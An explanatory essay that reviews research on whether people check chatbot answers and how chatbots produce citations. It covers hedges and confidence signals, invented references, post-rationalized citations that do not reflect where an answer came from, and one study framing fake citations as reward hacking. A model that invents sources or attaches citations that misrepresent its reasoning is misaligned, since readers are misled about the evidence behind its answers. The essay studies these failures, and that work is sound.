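Some of the people Ryser and colleagues surveyed wanted chatbots to show a confidence score or a clear warning. Users could then see which answers are most worth checking. In an early test, *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, half of them wrong. Two groups also saw a hedge on half of the answers, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but").

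The first-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 81% to 75% and raised accuracy from 64% to 73%. The impersonal hedges had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. People who saw first-person hedges said they had searched the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others, but they did not search significantly more overall than people who saw only unhedged answers. Having an AI answer at all reduced searching much more, from 93% of questions among people without one to 19% among people who saw only unhedged answers.

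The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. Extra doubt helped because half the answers were wrong. If a chatbot were right nine times out of ten, random hedges would mostly cast doubt on correct answers.

Kim and colleagues also compared what people reported with what they did, which the surveys of checking habits did not do. Depending on the group, participants said they had used their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, but they clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the list of links as reading the sources. One participant assumed an answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it.

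Later work tested more detailed signals. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, showed 192 Americans, nearly all with degrees, GPT-4o-mini's answers to eight hard medical questions. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, a second saw a single score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw uncertain words shaded in red.

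The scores for each step reduced checking. Participants who saw them clicked a link for 32% of answers, compared with 56% in the group with no scores, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. The red shading did not significantly change checking but raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The single score did not significantly change checking or agreement, but both it and the scores for each step made participants less confident in their own answers.

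Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the step-by-step diagram as a substitute for looking things up. It may also have helped them choose what to look up, since people who saw it searched less when the AI was right than when it was wrong, while the group with no scores showed no such difference. But accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, ranging from 62% to 66%. The questions were hard enough that looking things up often failed. One participant reported verifying carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the answers right. The designs also differed in the source of their confidence information as well as their level of detail, since the shading came from the model's probabilities for each word and the scores came from asking the model how sure it was.

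A signal can also lower people's trust in a model without changing how much they rely on its answers. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that marks which claims in an answer about research papers have evidence behind them. The 26 participants trusted the model less when they saw the marks, but relied on its answers about as much. With so few people, the study could have missed a small change in reliance.

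A chatbot's tone may affect how much people rely on it without affecting how often they check its answers. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, half the participants had a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. They checked about as often as those with a neutral chatbot, but when the chatbot was wrong, their odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high. The researchers think a friendly tone sways people, without their noticing, when sources conflict. Only seven participants mentioned the tone. However, the evidence for the effect is fairly weak, and the effect was not statistically significant when right and wrong answers were analyzed together.

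Mei and colleagues had more success with a tool that ranks doubtful details and explains what might be wrong with each. Their 18 participants could check only five statements per answer. They used an average of 1.75 checks on error-free statements when each sentence had a plain confidence label, and 0.13 when they had the ranked list. They also finished faster with the list, though they did not judge the statements significantly more accurately. One participant said they would never verify a sentence the tool had left unmarked, so errors the tool misses may become harder to catch.

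### What changes after an error gets through

A missed error may lower a person's estimate of *p*. If someone thought a chatbot was right 98% of the time and now thinks 90%, the longest check worth doing in the tax example rises from about 1 minute to 4.8 minutes. People can also keep the same estimate but change how they work.

Anthropic heard 18 substantial accounts of an error that got past the user. Half of the people who gave them, about nine, said it had changed how they work. Some now have Claude quote the source text before it gives a recommendation or analysis, so they can easily check the conclusion against the passage. Others approve each step of a long task instead of reviewing only the end result, so they can catch a mistake before later work builds on it. Still others have one AI agent do the work while other agents check different parts. This takes little of the user's time,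 but it helps only if the checking agents can catch errors that the first one misses.

Nobody measured whether these people now catch more errors. Anthropic also warns that people remember dramatic failures better than ordinary ones, so the accounts probably overrepresent serious errors, which give people more reason to change their habits.

In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 49% said hallucinations had left their trust unchanged, 20% reported a slight decrease and 31% a significant one. The survey itself caused some of the decrease by showing respondents an example of a hallucination, because some had not known that such errors happen. "Now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure", one wrote. Someone who already expects one answer in ten to be wrong can take an error seriously and still have little reason to trust AI less.

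Only errors that people notice can affect their trust. In the same survey, 68% said they had experienced a hallucination, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. People who rarely check will notice fewer errors, which may be part of why they keep trusting a chatbot.

Few people expect to change their habits after a single error. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) studied how people react when a chatbot apologises for different kinds of error. About 15% said they expected to change how they used AI after a hallucination, compared with about 9% after an ordinary factual error. After a hallucination, 20% said their trust would depend on how the AI performed in future.

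Users' trust in a chatbot after an error also depends on who corrects it. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a chatbot that corrected its own mistake kept its credibility better than one corrected by a web page or another chatbot. Both had made the same mistake, so users had just as much reason to check the next answer from either, but those who saw the chatbot correct itself may have felt less need to.

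Most of the 21 students Zhou interviewed said their trust in AI answers had changed gradually. Sixteen had at first trusted answers that sounded fluent and technical, and 18 came to see that a convincing answer could be wrong. One got a bad grade after relying on a wrong answer to a physics problem. Another asked the same question three times and got three different answers. Two had been sceptical from the start. Zhou interviewed each student only once, so they were describing the change from memory and may have made it tidier than it was.

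Studies that follow the same users over time depend less on memory, but the ones available measured trust, not checking. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), people rated a model's answers soon after getting them and again about 44 hours later. When trust ratings changed, they mostly fell. In the meantime, some people had tried the advice, such as a recipe, and others had consulted websites, apps, other models or people. A rating given right after an answer can therefore be too high because the person has not yet used the answer. Two days is too short to show whether anyone formed a new habit.

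Trust can also rise with use. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) surveyed the same students after a first session with GitHub Copilot, which writes code, and again after longer use. After the first session, 60% of newcomers said their trust had increased, compared with 39% of those who had used Copilot before, but the difference was not statistically significant.

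Experience alone may do little to reduce overreliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) compared people who used AI at different frequencies on a set of science questions. Every group's overreliance rate was between 27% and 30%, and people who regularly used AI to check facts did no better than those who did so occasionally. The study compared different people at one time, so it can't rule out that some individuals had become more careful. But frequent users had presumably seen more errors than occasional users, and they still relied on wrong answers about as often.

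## Asking the model where a claim comes from

People who doubt an answer often ask the chatbot for its source. The chatbot can't look up where it learned the claim, because training leaves a language model with no record of which text a statement came from. It can produce a citation in three ways, depending on whether it can search the web and when it does.

### How a chatbot produces a citation

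Without a web search, the model can only recall a reference from training. It generates the reference as it does any other text, with a title that suits the topic, likely authors, a journal and a year. It usually gets the details of famous papers right because they appear many times in the training text. An obscure paper may appear only once, and the model then fills in plausible details, as with the birthdays that Kalai and colleagues asked about.

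The errors fit this explanation. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models without web access to supply a missing reference in passages from biomedical papers. When a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, the journal was right 97% of the time but the list of authors only 52%. The wrong lists typically had the correct first author and invented co-authors.

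A chatbot with web search can instead cite pages that it retrieved before answering. This comes closest to what the user is asking for, because those pages could have shaped the answer. The list of sources may still include pages that contributed nothing. In a study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues, three of the academics noticed that long replies cited at most five sources in the text, while the full list was much longer and in one case had 33.

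The chatbot can also search after it has answered. Suppose the model generated the old tax rate from its training, and the woman in Leeds asks where it came from. The software then searches for the claim, and the model cites one of the matching pages. The page is real and may well give that rate, but it can't have influenced an answer the model had already given.

A page found afterwards can still be good evidence if she reads it. But a search based on a wrong answer tends to return pages with the same mistake. She would do better to search for the current rate without mentioning the chatbot's figure.

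A chatbot may settle on an answer first and add a citation afterward, even when it has searched for sources. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany and has two documents, one stating that Berlin is the capital and one praising Berlin's nightlife. The model can answer "Berlin" from its training and then cite whichever document contains the word. Citing the nightlife document would be wrong, but even if the model correctly cites the other one, that document may have had nothing to do with the answer, and a reader can't tell. Wallat and colleagues call citing this way *post-rationalization* and found it in up to 57% of citations in their experiment.

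Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with better controls on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In one case, they gave the model five passages and asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then copied four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, which mentioned neither Ledger nor the film, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

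The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a fourth set based on other web pages. A model that cited the passage it had used should not have switched. But because the researchers planted the matching words, these rates measure how easily such words attract a citation, not how many ordinary citations are misplaced.

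Larger models can also make little use of the documents they cite. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were given retrieved texts, some of them irrelevant, and had to use them to answer scientific questions, but both answered mostly from their training. GPT-5.5 scored 0.42 out of 1 for how well the cited texts supported its answers, compared with 0.76 for a system designed to correct citations.

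### A researcher who asked three times

In the study of academics by Visani Scozzi and colleagues, a postdoc in human-computer interaction used the free version of ChatGPT to look for literature. Her research area was new, and the chatbot struggled to find relevant earlier work. She asked for sources three times. ChatGPT gave her invented references in a convincing academic style and repeated the same two links, which were only partly relevant. She looked for one of the references on the page ChatGPT had linked and then in Google Scholar, but found it in neither.

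There may have been little for the chatbot to find. If so, the most useful reply would have been that it had found nothing. It relied on the same training and the same scarce literature for each new request, so there was no more reason to trust the third set of references than the first.

### Four questions about one claim

A citation raises four questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, whether it is reliable, and whether it is typical of the wider evidence. For example, a chatbot might say that magnesium tablets help people fall asleep sooner and, when a user asks for a source, name a trial in a medical journal.

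The user searches for the title and finds that the trial exists. He reads the summary, which says that people who took magnesium slept longer but fell asleep no faster, so the trial does not support the claim. If it had, he would still need to know whether the trial was any good, because one with 12 volunteers and no comparison group could not show much. Even a large, careful trial might be the only one of ten to find a benefit, and citing it alone would then misrepresent the evidence.

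The work also gets harder. Finding the title takes a minute, and checking the claim means reading at least part of the source. Judging the trial takes some expertise. To learn about the other nine trials, he has to look for studies the chatbot left out.

### Whether the source exists

Invented references were the best-known failure of the early chatbots. In 2023 a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers who had filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The same year, Walters and Wilder checked 636 references that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had generated from their training, and found that 55% of GPT-3.5's and 18% of GPT-4's were invented (cited in Naser, 2026, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*).

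Web search has made invented sources much rarer, but models without it still produce them often. Naser asked ten models for references in four fields. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked four models for references to support 144 claims. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) checked references that three AI tools from mid-2025 had found but human reviewers had not. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether web links worked.

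| Audit | Systems | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | 26 models without web search | 24,518 responses | 55% invented a reference |
| Naser | 10 models recalling references from training | 69,557 references | 11% to 57% invented, depending on the model |
| Zhao and colleagues | 4 models without web search | 17,443 references | At most 47.5% confirmed as real for any model |
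| *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* | ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT Deep Research and Gemini | 641 references | 3% invented |
| Rao and colleagues | 10 models and research agents, most with web search | Links in answers to 100 research questions | 3% to 13% of links probably never existed |

The gap between recalled references and those from search tools is large, although the samples and definitions differ too much for exact comparison. ChatGPT Deep Research, which searches the web in several steps before writing a report, invented none of its physics references and got every detail right in 78% of them. Across all three tools tested on physics, however, 64% of references were to real papers but had some detail wrong.

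Newer models invent references less often, even without a search. Among the five models released in 2026 that Topaz and colleagues tested, 35% of responses contained an invented reference. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of all 26 models tested, at 10%, largely because it declined 52% of the requests, saying it could not supply reliable details. When it did answer, 21% of its references were invented.

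A link can fail because the page has disappeared or because the model invented the address. To tell these apart, Rao and colleagues looked up each broken link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted a link as invented if the archive had no copy, though the archive misses some real pages. Between 5% and 18% of links failed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst when it ran as a deep research agent, with an average of 113 links per question. Such failures are easy to fix. When the researchers gave three newer models a tool for testing links, fewer than 1% of the links in the final answers were confirmed as broken.

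A reference that a user can't find may still be real. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) examined 100 titles from GPT-5.1 that had no match in a large database. Twenty-eight were invented, 51 were real works with inaccurate titles, and 21 were exact matches that the database search had missed. Of 100 such titles from the older Claude 3.5 Haiku, 73 were invented. Searching by author and subject may find a paper that a title search misses.

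Repeating a request can help if the attempts are separate. Naser found that when at least three models named the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time. When one model named it in at least two separate attempts, it was real 88.9% of the time. Many training texts mention a well-known paper, so it keeps coming up, while invented references tend to vary, as the three wrong birthdays did. The postdoc's repeated requests weren't separate, because ChatGPT's earlier replies were still in the conversation. Even when several models or separate attempts agree on a reference, this shows only that the paper probably exists.

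### Whether the source supports the claim

When models search the web, they cite real sources that don't support their claims much more often than they invent sources. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by having them write researched answers to 130 questions and comparing each cited sentence with its source. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% were relevant, but the pages supported only 48% of its claims.

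These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the source may not have been meant to cover. The software also counted a claim as unsupported when the language model evaluating it gave an uncertain verdict.

Other audits nevertheless found similar rates. The largest, *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), asked ten search models 11,200 questions from online forums and found that 30.6% of the 761,495 citations it analysed distorted the source or had no basis in it. The rate ranged from 12% for a Claude Haiku model to 45% for the worst model. Most citations were either fully supported or not supported at all. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that about 30% of statements by GPT-4o with web search lacked support from their sources, according to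 *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026). *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found citation accuracy of 40% to 80% for AI search engines and deep research tools.

A reasonable middle estimate is that three in ten citations from the search models of 2025 and early 2026 were unsupported. The rate for any particular answer depends on the model, how it used its sources, and how strictly the auditor judges support.

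One cause of error is that models often cite a page after seeing only a snippet of it in the search results. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested seven model set-ups on identical search results, and some opened no page in as many as 76% of cases. Citations misrepresented their source 6.4% of the time when the model had seen only snippets, and 2.3% of the time when it had opened the cited page. Both rates are far below those in the other audits, perhaps because the tasks were narrower than writing a research report.

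However, more searching can lower the share of a model's claims that are supported. Onweller and colleagues varied the number of searches and other tool calls two models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links remained as reliable and relevant as before. Opening a page probably helps a model describe that page, while collecting material from dozens of pages gives it more to mix up. A long report with many citations may therefore need more checking per claim than a short answer.

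Errors of this kind are hard to spot because the source is usually about the right subject. One academic told Visani Scozzi and colleagues that a paper had looked quite relevant from its title, but when she checked the paper itself, it didn't answer her question. Models have the same difficulty. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered citations in American legal documents and asked 14 model set-ups whether each one supported the text. The models detected 93% to 100% of the citations to an unrelated case, but in court opinions they detected only 37% to 61% of the citations to the wrong page of the right case. They tended to accept a page because it concerned the same legal topic.

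### Whether the source is good and represents the evidence

A source can support a claim and still be a poor reason to believe it. Seo and colleagues had experts rate how suitable different types of source were for different subjects. For example, a personal blog might do for a cooking question but not for a medical one. By their ratings, 27.1% of citations came from an unsuitable type of source, and the rate nearly doubled for most models on subjects such as health and money. Blogs and social media made up 29% of all citations, company pages 21%, and research 9%.

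Models that were good at choosing suitable types of sources were often bad at representing them accurately, and vice versa. GPT-5 cited an unsuitable type of source only 8% of the time but misrepresented its sources 42% of the time. The Claude Haiku model that was most faithful to its sources chose an unsuitable type 30% of the time. The published rates imply that only about half of all citations used a suitable type of source and represented it accurately.

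The ratings apply to types of source, so they don't account for an official page that is out of date or a blogger who is an expert. Seo and colleagues also chose forums on subjects where companies have an interest in shaping opinion, so company pages probably appeared more often than they would for ordinary questions.

Checking whether a source represents the wider evidence is harder, because the person checking has to know what the chatbot left out. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues studied this by asking AI search engines and deep research tools questions on which people disagree. The search engines often gave one-sided and very confident answers. The deep research tools were less overconfident but still highly one-sided, even when they cited sources thoroughly.

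References recalled from training are also biased towards famous papers. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier research in which models favoured highly cited papers even more than human authors do. In Naser's audit, the median real reference had between 359 and 1,133 citations, depending on the model. A famous paper is often a good place to start, but a model that favours such papers may miss a recent study that contradicts them. In the magnesium example, the model might name the celebrated trial but omit all nine that found no benefit.

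### How the wording of the request matters

Simply asking a model to "give me sources" can lead it to invent more citations when it has no web access. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked open models 900 questions about court cases and scientific papers, with several versions of each prompt. Among models trained to follow instructions, the estimated share of answers with an invented citation was 34% when the prompt contained only the question and 74% when it also asked for at least two academic citations. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations raised the share to only 45%, so length explains only a small part of the increase.

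The models may have invented citations because they were asked for two, whether or not they could recall two suitable papers. Asking for two also gives each answer more chances to include an invented one. The rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use because a third of the questions had no correct source. Commercial chatbots with web search may respond differently.

Naboulsi also tested a prompt that told the models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. The share of answers with any citation, real or invented, fell from 68% to 32%. So at most 32% of answers to this prompt could contain an invented citation, compared with about half when the prompt asked for citations. The instruction may also have suppressed some real references, but it is a sensible addition to a request for sources.

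Asking for recent work is riskier than asking for classics. In Naser's experiment, models invented 74% of references when asked for "recent and influential" work and 55% when asked for "seminal and foundational" work, and the gap appeared in all ten models. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that restricting the publication dates sharply lowered the share of references they could confirm. Recent papers appear less often in training text, so requests for them depend more on web search. Giving the model a list of real papers to choose from avoids most of the problem. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models restricted to such a list cited something outside it at most 1.2% of the time.

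Some people, including two of the academics, ask for "reliable" or "verifiable" sources. None of these experiments tested whether such adjectives help. These words tell a model with web search what kind of page to prefer, but a model without web search has no list of real papers to consult.

Anthropic recommends asking Claude to quote the exact passage behind each factual claim, give the link or page number, and label anything from general knowledge "unsourced". It reports no test of whether this makes citations more accurate.

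Asking for an exact quotation should make checking faster, because the user can search the source for those words. When a chatbot had paraphrased, the academics often couldn't find the passage by searching. But a model can also generate a false quotation. Verma shows a citation from a real court filing that names an existing case but quotes a sentence that does not appear in it. One of the academics checked a quotation from ChatGPT and found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph. She accepted it and did not check the next two quotations.

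Software can rule out false quotations by copying passages instead of generating them. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) built a research tool that answers only with text copied word for word from papers. The tool can still choose the wrong text, so a genuine quotation may be irrelevant. Its best model scored 53.6 out of 100 for how closely its selections matched those of human experts.

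Verma tested a related instruction on models that check citations. When told to verify that the cited page itself supported the claim, the models caught 10 to 28 percentage points more of the wrong-page errors in court opinions, but they also rejected more valid citations.

The "unsourced" label depends on the model distinguishing what it took from a page from what it generated from training. The experiments on post-rationalization suggest that it often can't, or at least that its citations don't reflect the difference. The model's internal activity may contain information that a label could use. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of one small model, and given one real and one invented citation, the classifier picked out the invented one about 89% of the time. But reading a model's internal activity is very different from having the model report on itself, and the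 study did not test whether the model could label its own inventions. Claims marked "unsourced" are a good place to start checking, but the others need checking too.

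## What a citation does to the reader's trust

Chatbots often cite pages that don't support their claims, but readers can find this out only by opening the pages. A citation helps readers catch errors if it prompts them to check the page, but it makes wrong answers more convincing if they take it as proof. Researchers have tested which happens by adding citations to only some answers, swapping in irrelevant ones, and recording who opens them.

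### How much citations raise trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ten questions of their own on a website that answered with ChatGPT. Depending on the group, the answers had zero, one or five citations. Some people got relevant citations, which the software found by searching Google for the text of the finished answer. Others got links that belonged to other participants' questions. Each citation appeared only as a number, and holding the mouse over it showed the web address. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

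Participants gave higher ratings to answers with citations, but five citations raised ratings no more than one did. Even irrelevant citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones. The effects were small. The published test implies that the number of citations accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. The test also treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

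Participants hovered over a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%, and they tended to trust those answers less. Ding and colleagues connect this with the philosopher Annette Baier's view that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them, which would mean that people checked because they already had doubts. But seeing an unsuitable address may also have lowered their trust, and the study can't separate the two explanations because participants chose when to check. Answers whose irrelevant citations they had checked got an average rating of 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations.

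A relevant citation and an irrelevant one look the same until someone checks the address, so the difference in trust between them presumably comes from the 42% of participants who checked at least once. After seeing one strange address, these participants may have rated later answers lower too.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 American adults in March and April 2024. Participants read Google's AI-generated answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation, and rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness. On a seven-point scale, the average trust rating was 0.09 points higher among the 785 people who saw the answers with reference links than among the 814 who saw the same answers without links. That is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. When the researchers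 reshuffled the groups at random, a difference that large came up about 3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely but not negligible explanation.

The links clearly raised trust on only three of the nine questions. One was about government policy to fight inflation. People trusted Google's answer more when they could see its references, even though it was partly wrong. It included measures against deflation, the opposite problem, and cited an article about deflation.

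Li and Aral also replaced one link in some answers with a broken link or a link to an irrelevant page. This lowered trust by 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant. Participants spent the most time on the first answer they saw, but even there a bad link did not significantly change their rating.

The researchers conclude that references increase trust even when they are invented or broken. Their evidence is narrower than that claim because they changed only one link per answer, so someone could have opened a good link and been satisfied. The margin of error also allows for a drop in trust of about 0.05 points, roughly half of what the references had added. The experiment is good evidence that people overlook a single bad link, but it can't show how they would react if every reference were invented.

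### When sources reduce reliance on wrong answers

A person can trust an answer slightly more without being more likely to use it. Kim, who led the study on hedges, later ran an experiment on reliance with Vaughan and other colleagues. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) measured reliance by whether people adopted the AI's answer. The researchers gave 308 American adults eight hard questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with a response from an invented AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The response could include an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web. The table shows how often they gave the same answer as Theta.

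| What the response contained | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources without an explanation had a more useful effect, since they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. (People agreed with bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

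Chatbots nearly always explain their answers, however, so the most realistic comparison is between explanations with and without sources. Adding sources to explanations lowered agreement with wrong answers by only 6 percentage points. Theta was also much less accurate than current chatbots. If it had been right nine times out of ten and people had behaved the same way, they would have answered 74% of questions correctly with both explanations and sources, 72% with explanations alone and 69% with sources alone. People given only sources accept fewer wrong answers, but they also reject more right ones.

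Participants opened a link for 26% of the responses that had links, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, they reached the right answer 37% of the time if they had opened a link, 24% if they had not, and about 20% if there were no links to open. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the difference between 37% and 24% may come from more careful people clicking more. Even after opening a link, participants accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

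Sources also made people more confident when Theta was wrong. When Theta gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's average confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, and the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65% to 47%. Some of these people had good reason to be confident because they had correctly rejected Theta's answer, but 68% had accepted it.

Contradictions may have helped people reject wrong answers more than links did. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it did not. The contradictions occurred naturally on particular questions, so those questions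 may also have been easier to get right.

In an earlier study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One question involved doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board, and ChatGPT used the wrong board size. One participant at first accepted its answer, then checked the sources, noticed the mistake and corrected it. In all, participants reached the right answer 11 times when ChatGPT's was wrong, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources.

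These results depend on good sources. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or worthless links might do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy. Sohn, Hong and Park (2025), in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, tested irrelevant sources in a pilot study with six people. A version of ChatGPT answered trivia questions, half of them wrongly, and a button opened a source that either supported the answer or was irrelevant. Some answers began with "I'm not sure".

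Participants opened the source for 70% of hedged answers and 30% of unhedged ones. When they opened it, they adopted 58% of the answers with a matching source but only 16% of those with an unrelated one. The difference was much smaller when answers with unopened sources were included. Participants then adopted 57% of hedged answers with matching sources and 50% of those with unrelated ones. For unhedged answers, the figures were 63% and 60%.

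The results suggest that an unrelated source makes people less likely to adopt an answer only if they open the source, and that a hedge can prompt them to open it. But the exact figures are unreliable. They imply that when participants left the source unopened, they adopted nearly every answer with an unrelated source but only about six in ten with a matching one, though they couldn't have known which was which. With six participants, this difference could be chance. Sohn and colleagues also don't report how often participants ended up with the right answer, and a matching source can support a wrong answer.

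### What people use the sources for

In *When the source is a bot*, Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026) watched 30 adults research everyday scientific questions with Google and Bing Chat (later renamed Copilot). One question was whether a friend with little money should buy an expensive juice detox kit. They collected the data from June to August 2023, when most participants had little experience with such tools, so the habits they observed may since have changed.

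When using Google, every participant consulted at least three sources, and 23 went to official ones such as health ministry pages or academic articles. When using Bing Chat, half the participants opened the links it provided, mainly to check whether it had summarised them correctly, which the researchers call *representation evaluation*. They checked the chatbot against sources it had chosen instead of looking for independent ones.

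Comparing an answer with the pages it cites can catch unsupported claims but not a poor selection of sources. If Bing Chat had accurately summarised the web pages of three companies that sell juice kits, a participant who compared the summary with those pages would have found nothing wrong.

Twelve participants judged Bing Chat by the names of the sources it listed, without evaluating the sources themselves. One was disappointed to get news sites when he wanted scientific sources. "It never occurred to me to go into the sources it gave", one participant said. A dozen participants assumed that a machine would be more objective than people.

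None of the 30 participants asked Bing Chat how expert its sources were or why it had chosen them, although the researchers had introduced such questions in a practice session. Dabran-Zivan and colleagues regard this as a missed opportunity. It may have been a small one, because a chatbot's explanation of why it chose a source is no more reliable than its explanation of why it made an error. The researchers also recommend asking what other reliable sources conclude, which seems more promising because it may lead the chatbot to search again.

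*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reliance on citations among 20 people at a London university. Participants used Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. Many said they would need to check anything with real consequences. On factual matters, though, they trusted citations regardless of the website, and the presence of a citation was usually enough to convince them. One said they would not "go the extra step" of opening the website if the answer gave them what they needed.

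Another participant asked Copilot about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme. They noticed a web address ending in "org.uk", took it for a reliable health service site and opened it. The page was about SAGE & THYME, a training course on talking to people in distress. The participant still thought Copilot's claims were probably correct because they sounded logical, but began to wonder whether they were true. If the participant hadn't opened the link, they would have taken the respectable address as support for the answer.

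Participants who wanted to check further often used a search engine, which is also where they thought Copilot got its information. They were roughly right, since Copilot drew on Bing search results. This makes the check only partly independent, because a mistake that appears on many of the top pages could mislead both Copilot and the user. The user can still look past those pages and notice when sources disagree.

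### How often people open the links

People open far fewer links in ordinary use than in these studies. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview. They clicked a source cited in the overview on about 1% of visits to those pages, and an ordinary search result on 8%. On pages without an overview, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits.

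People also stopped browsing more often after seeing an overview, at 26% of visits compared with 16% without one. Both differences remained after the researchers controlled for search wording and individual habits. They could still have other causes, since Google shows overviews more often for some kinds of question than others. The 1% figure may be slightly low because the study counted only the first three links in each overview.

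*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) found similarly low rates for ChatGPT in the browsing of American desktop users. 5.4% of sessions led to a visit to another site, and in July 2025 only 1.3% of individual messages did. Many messages, such as a request to draft an email, get a reply with no links, so the rate for answers with citations is probably higher.

Users of Asta, a tool that writes reports on scientific literature, may click on sources mostly to read more about something useful. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026), the average click rate was 5.5% for reports that a language model judged to be high quality and 3.8% for low-quality ones. If people mainly clicked because they doubted a report, the low-quality reports should have drawn more clicks.

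| Study | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Visits to a page with an AI Overview that led to a click on a cited source | About 1% |
| *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* | ChatGPT messages followed by a visit to another site | 1.3% |
| *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* | ChatGPT sessions with at least one such visit | 5.4% |
| Ding and colleagues | Answers with citations where the participant looked at a web address | 9.8% |
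| Kim and colleagues | Responses with sources where the participant opened a link | 26% |
| Dabran-Zivan and colleagues | Participants who opened Bing Chat's sources to check its summary | 50% |

These rates use different units, so they can't be ranked exactly. A session can contain many messages, and a person who opens one link in an hour of research counts fully in the last row. Study participants also know that someone is watching or that their task is to answer questions, while in ordinary use many answers matter too little to be worth checking.

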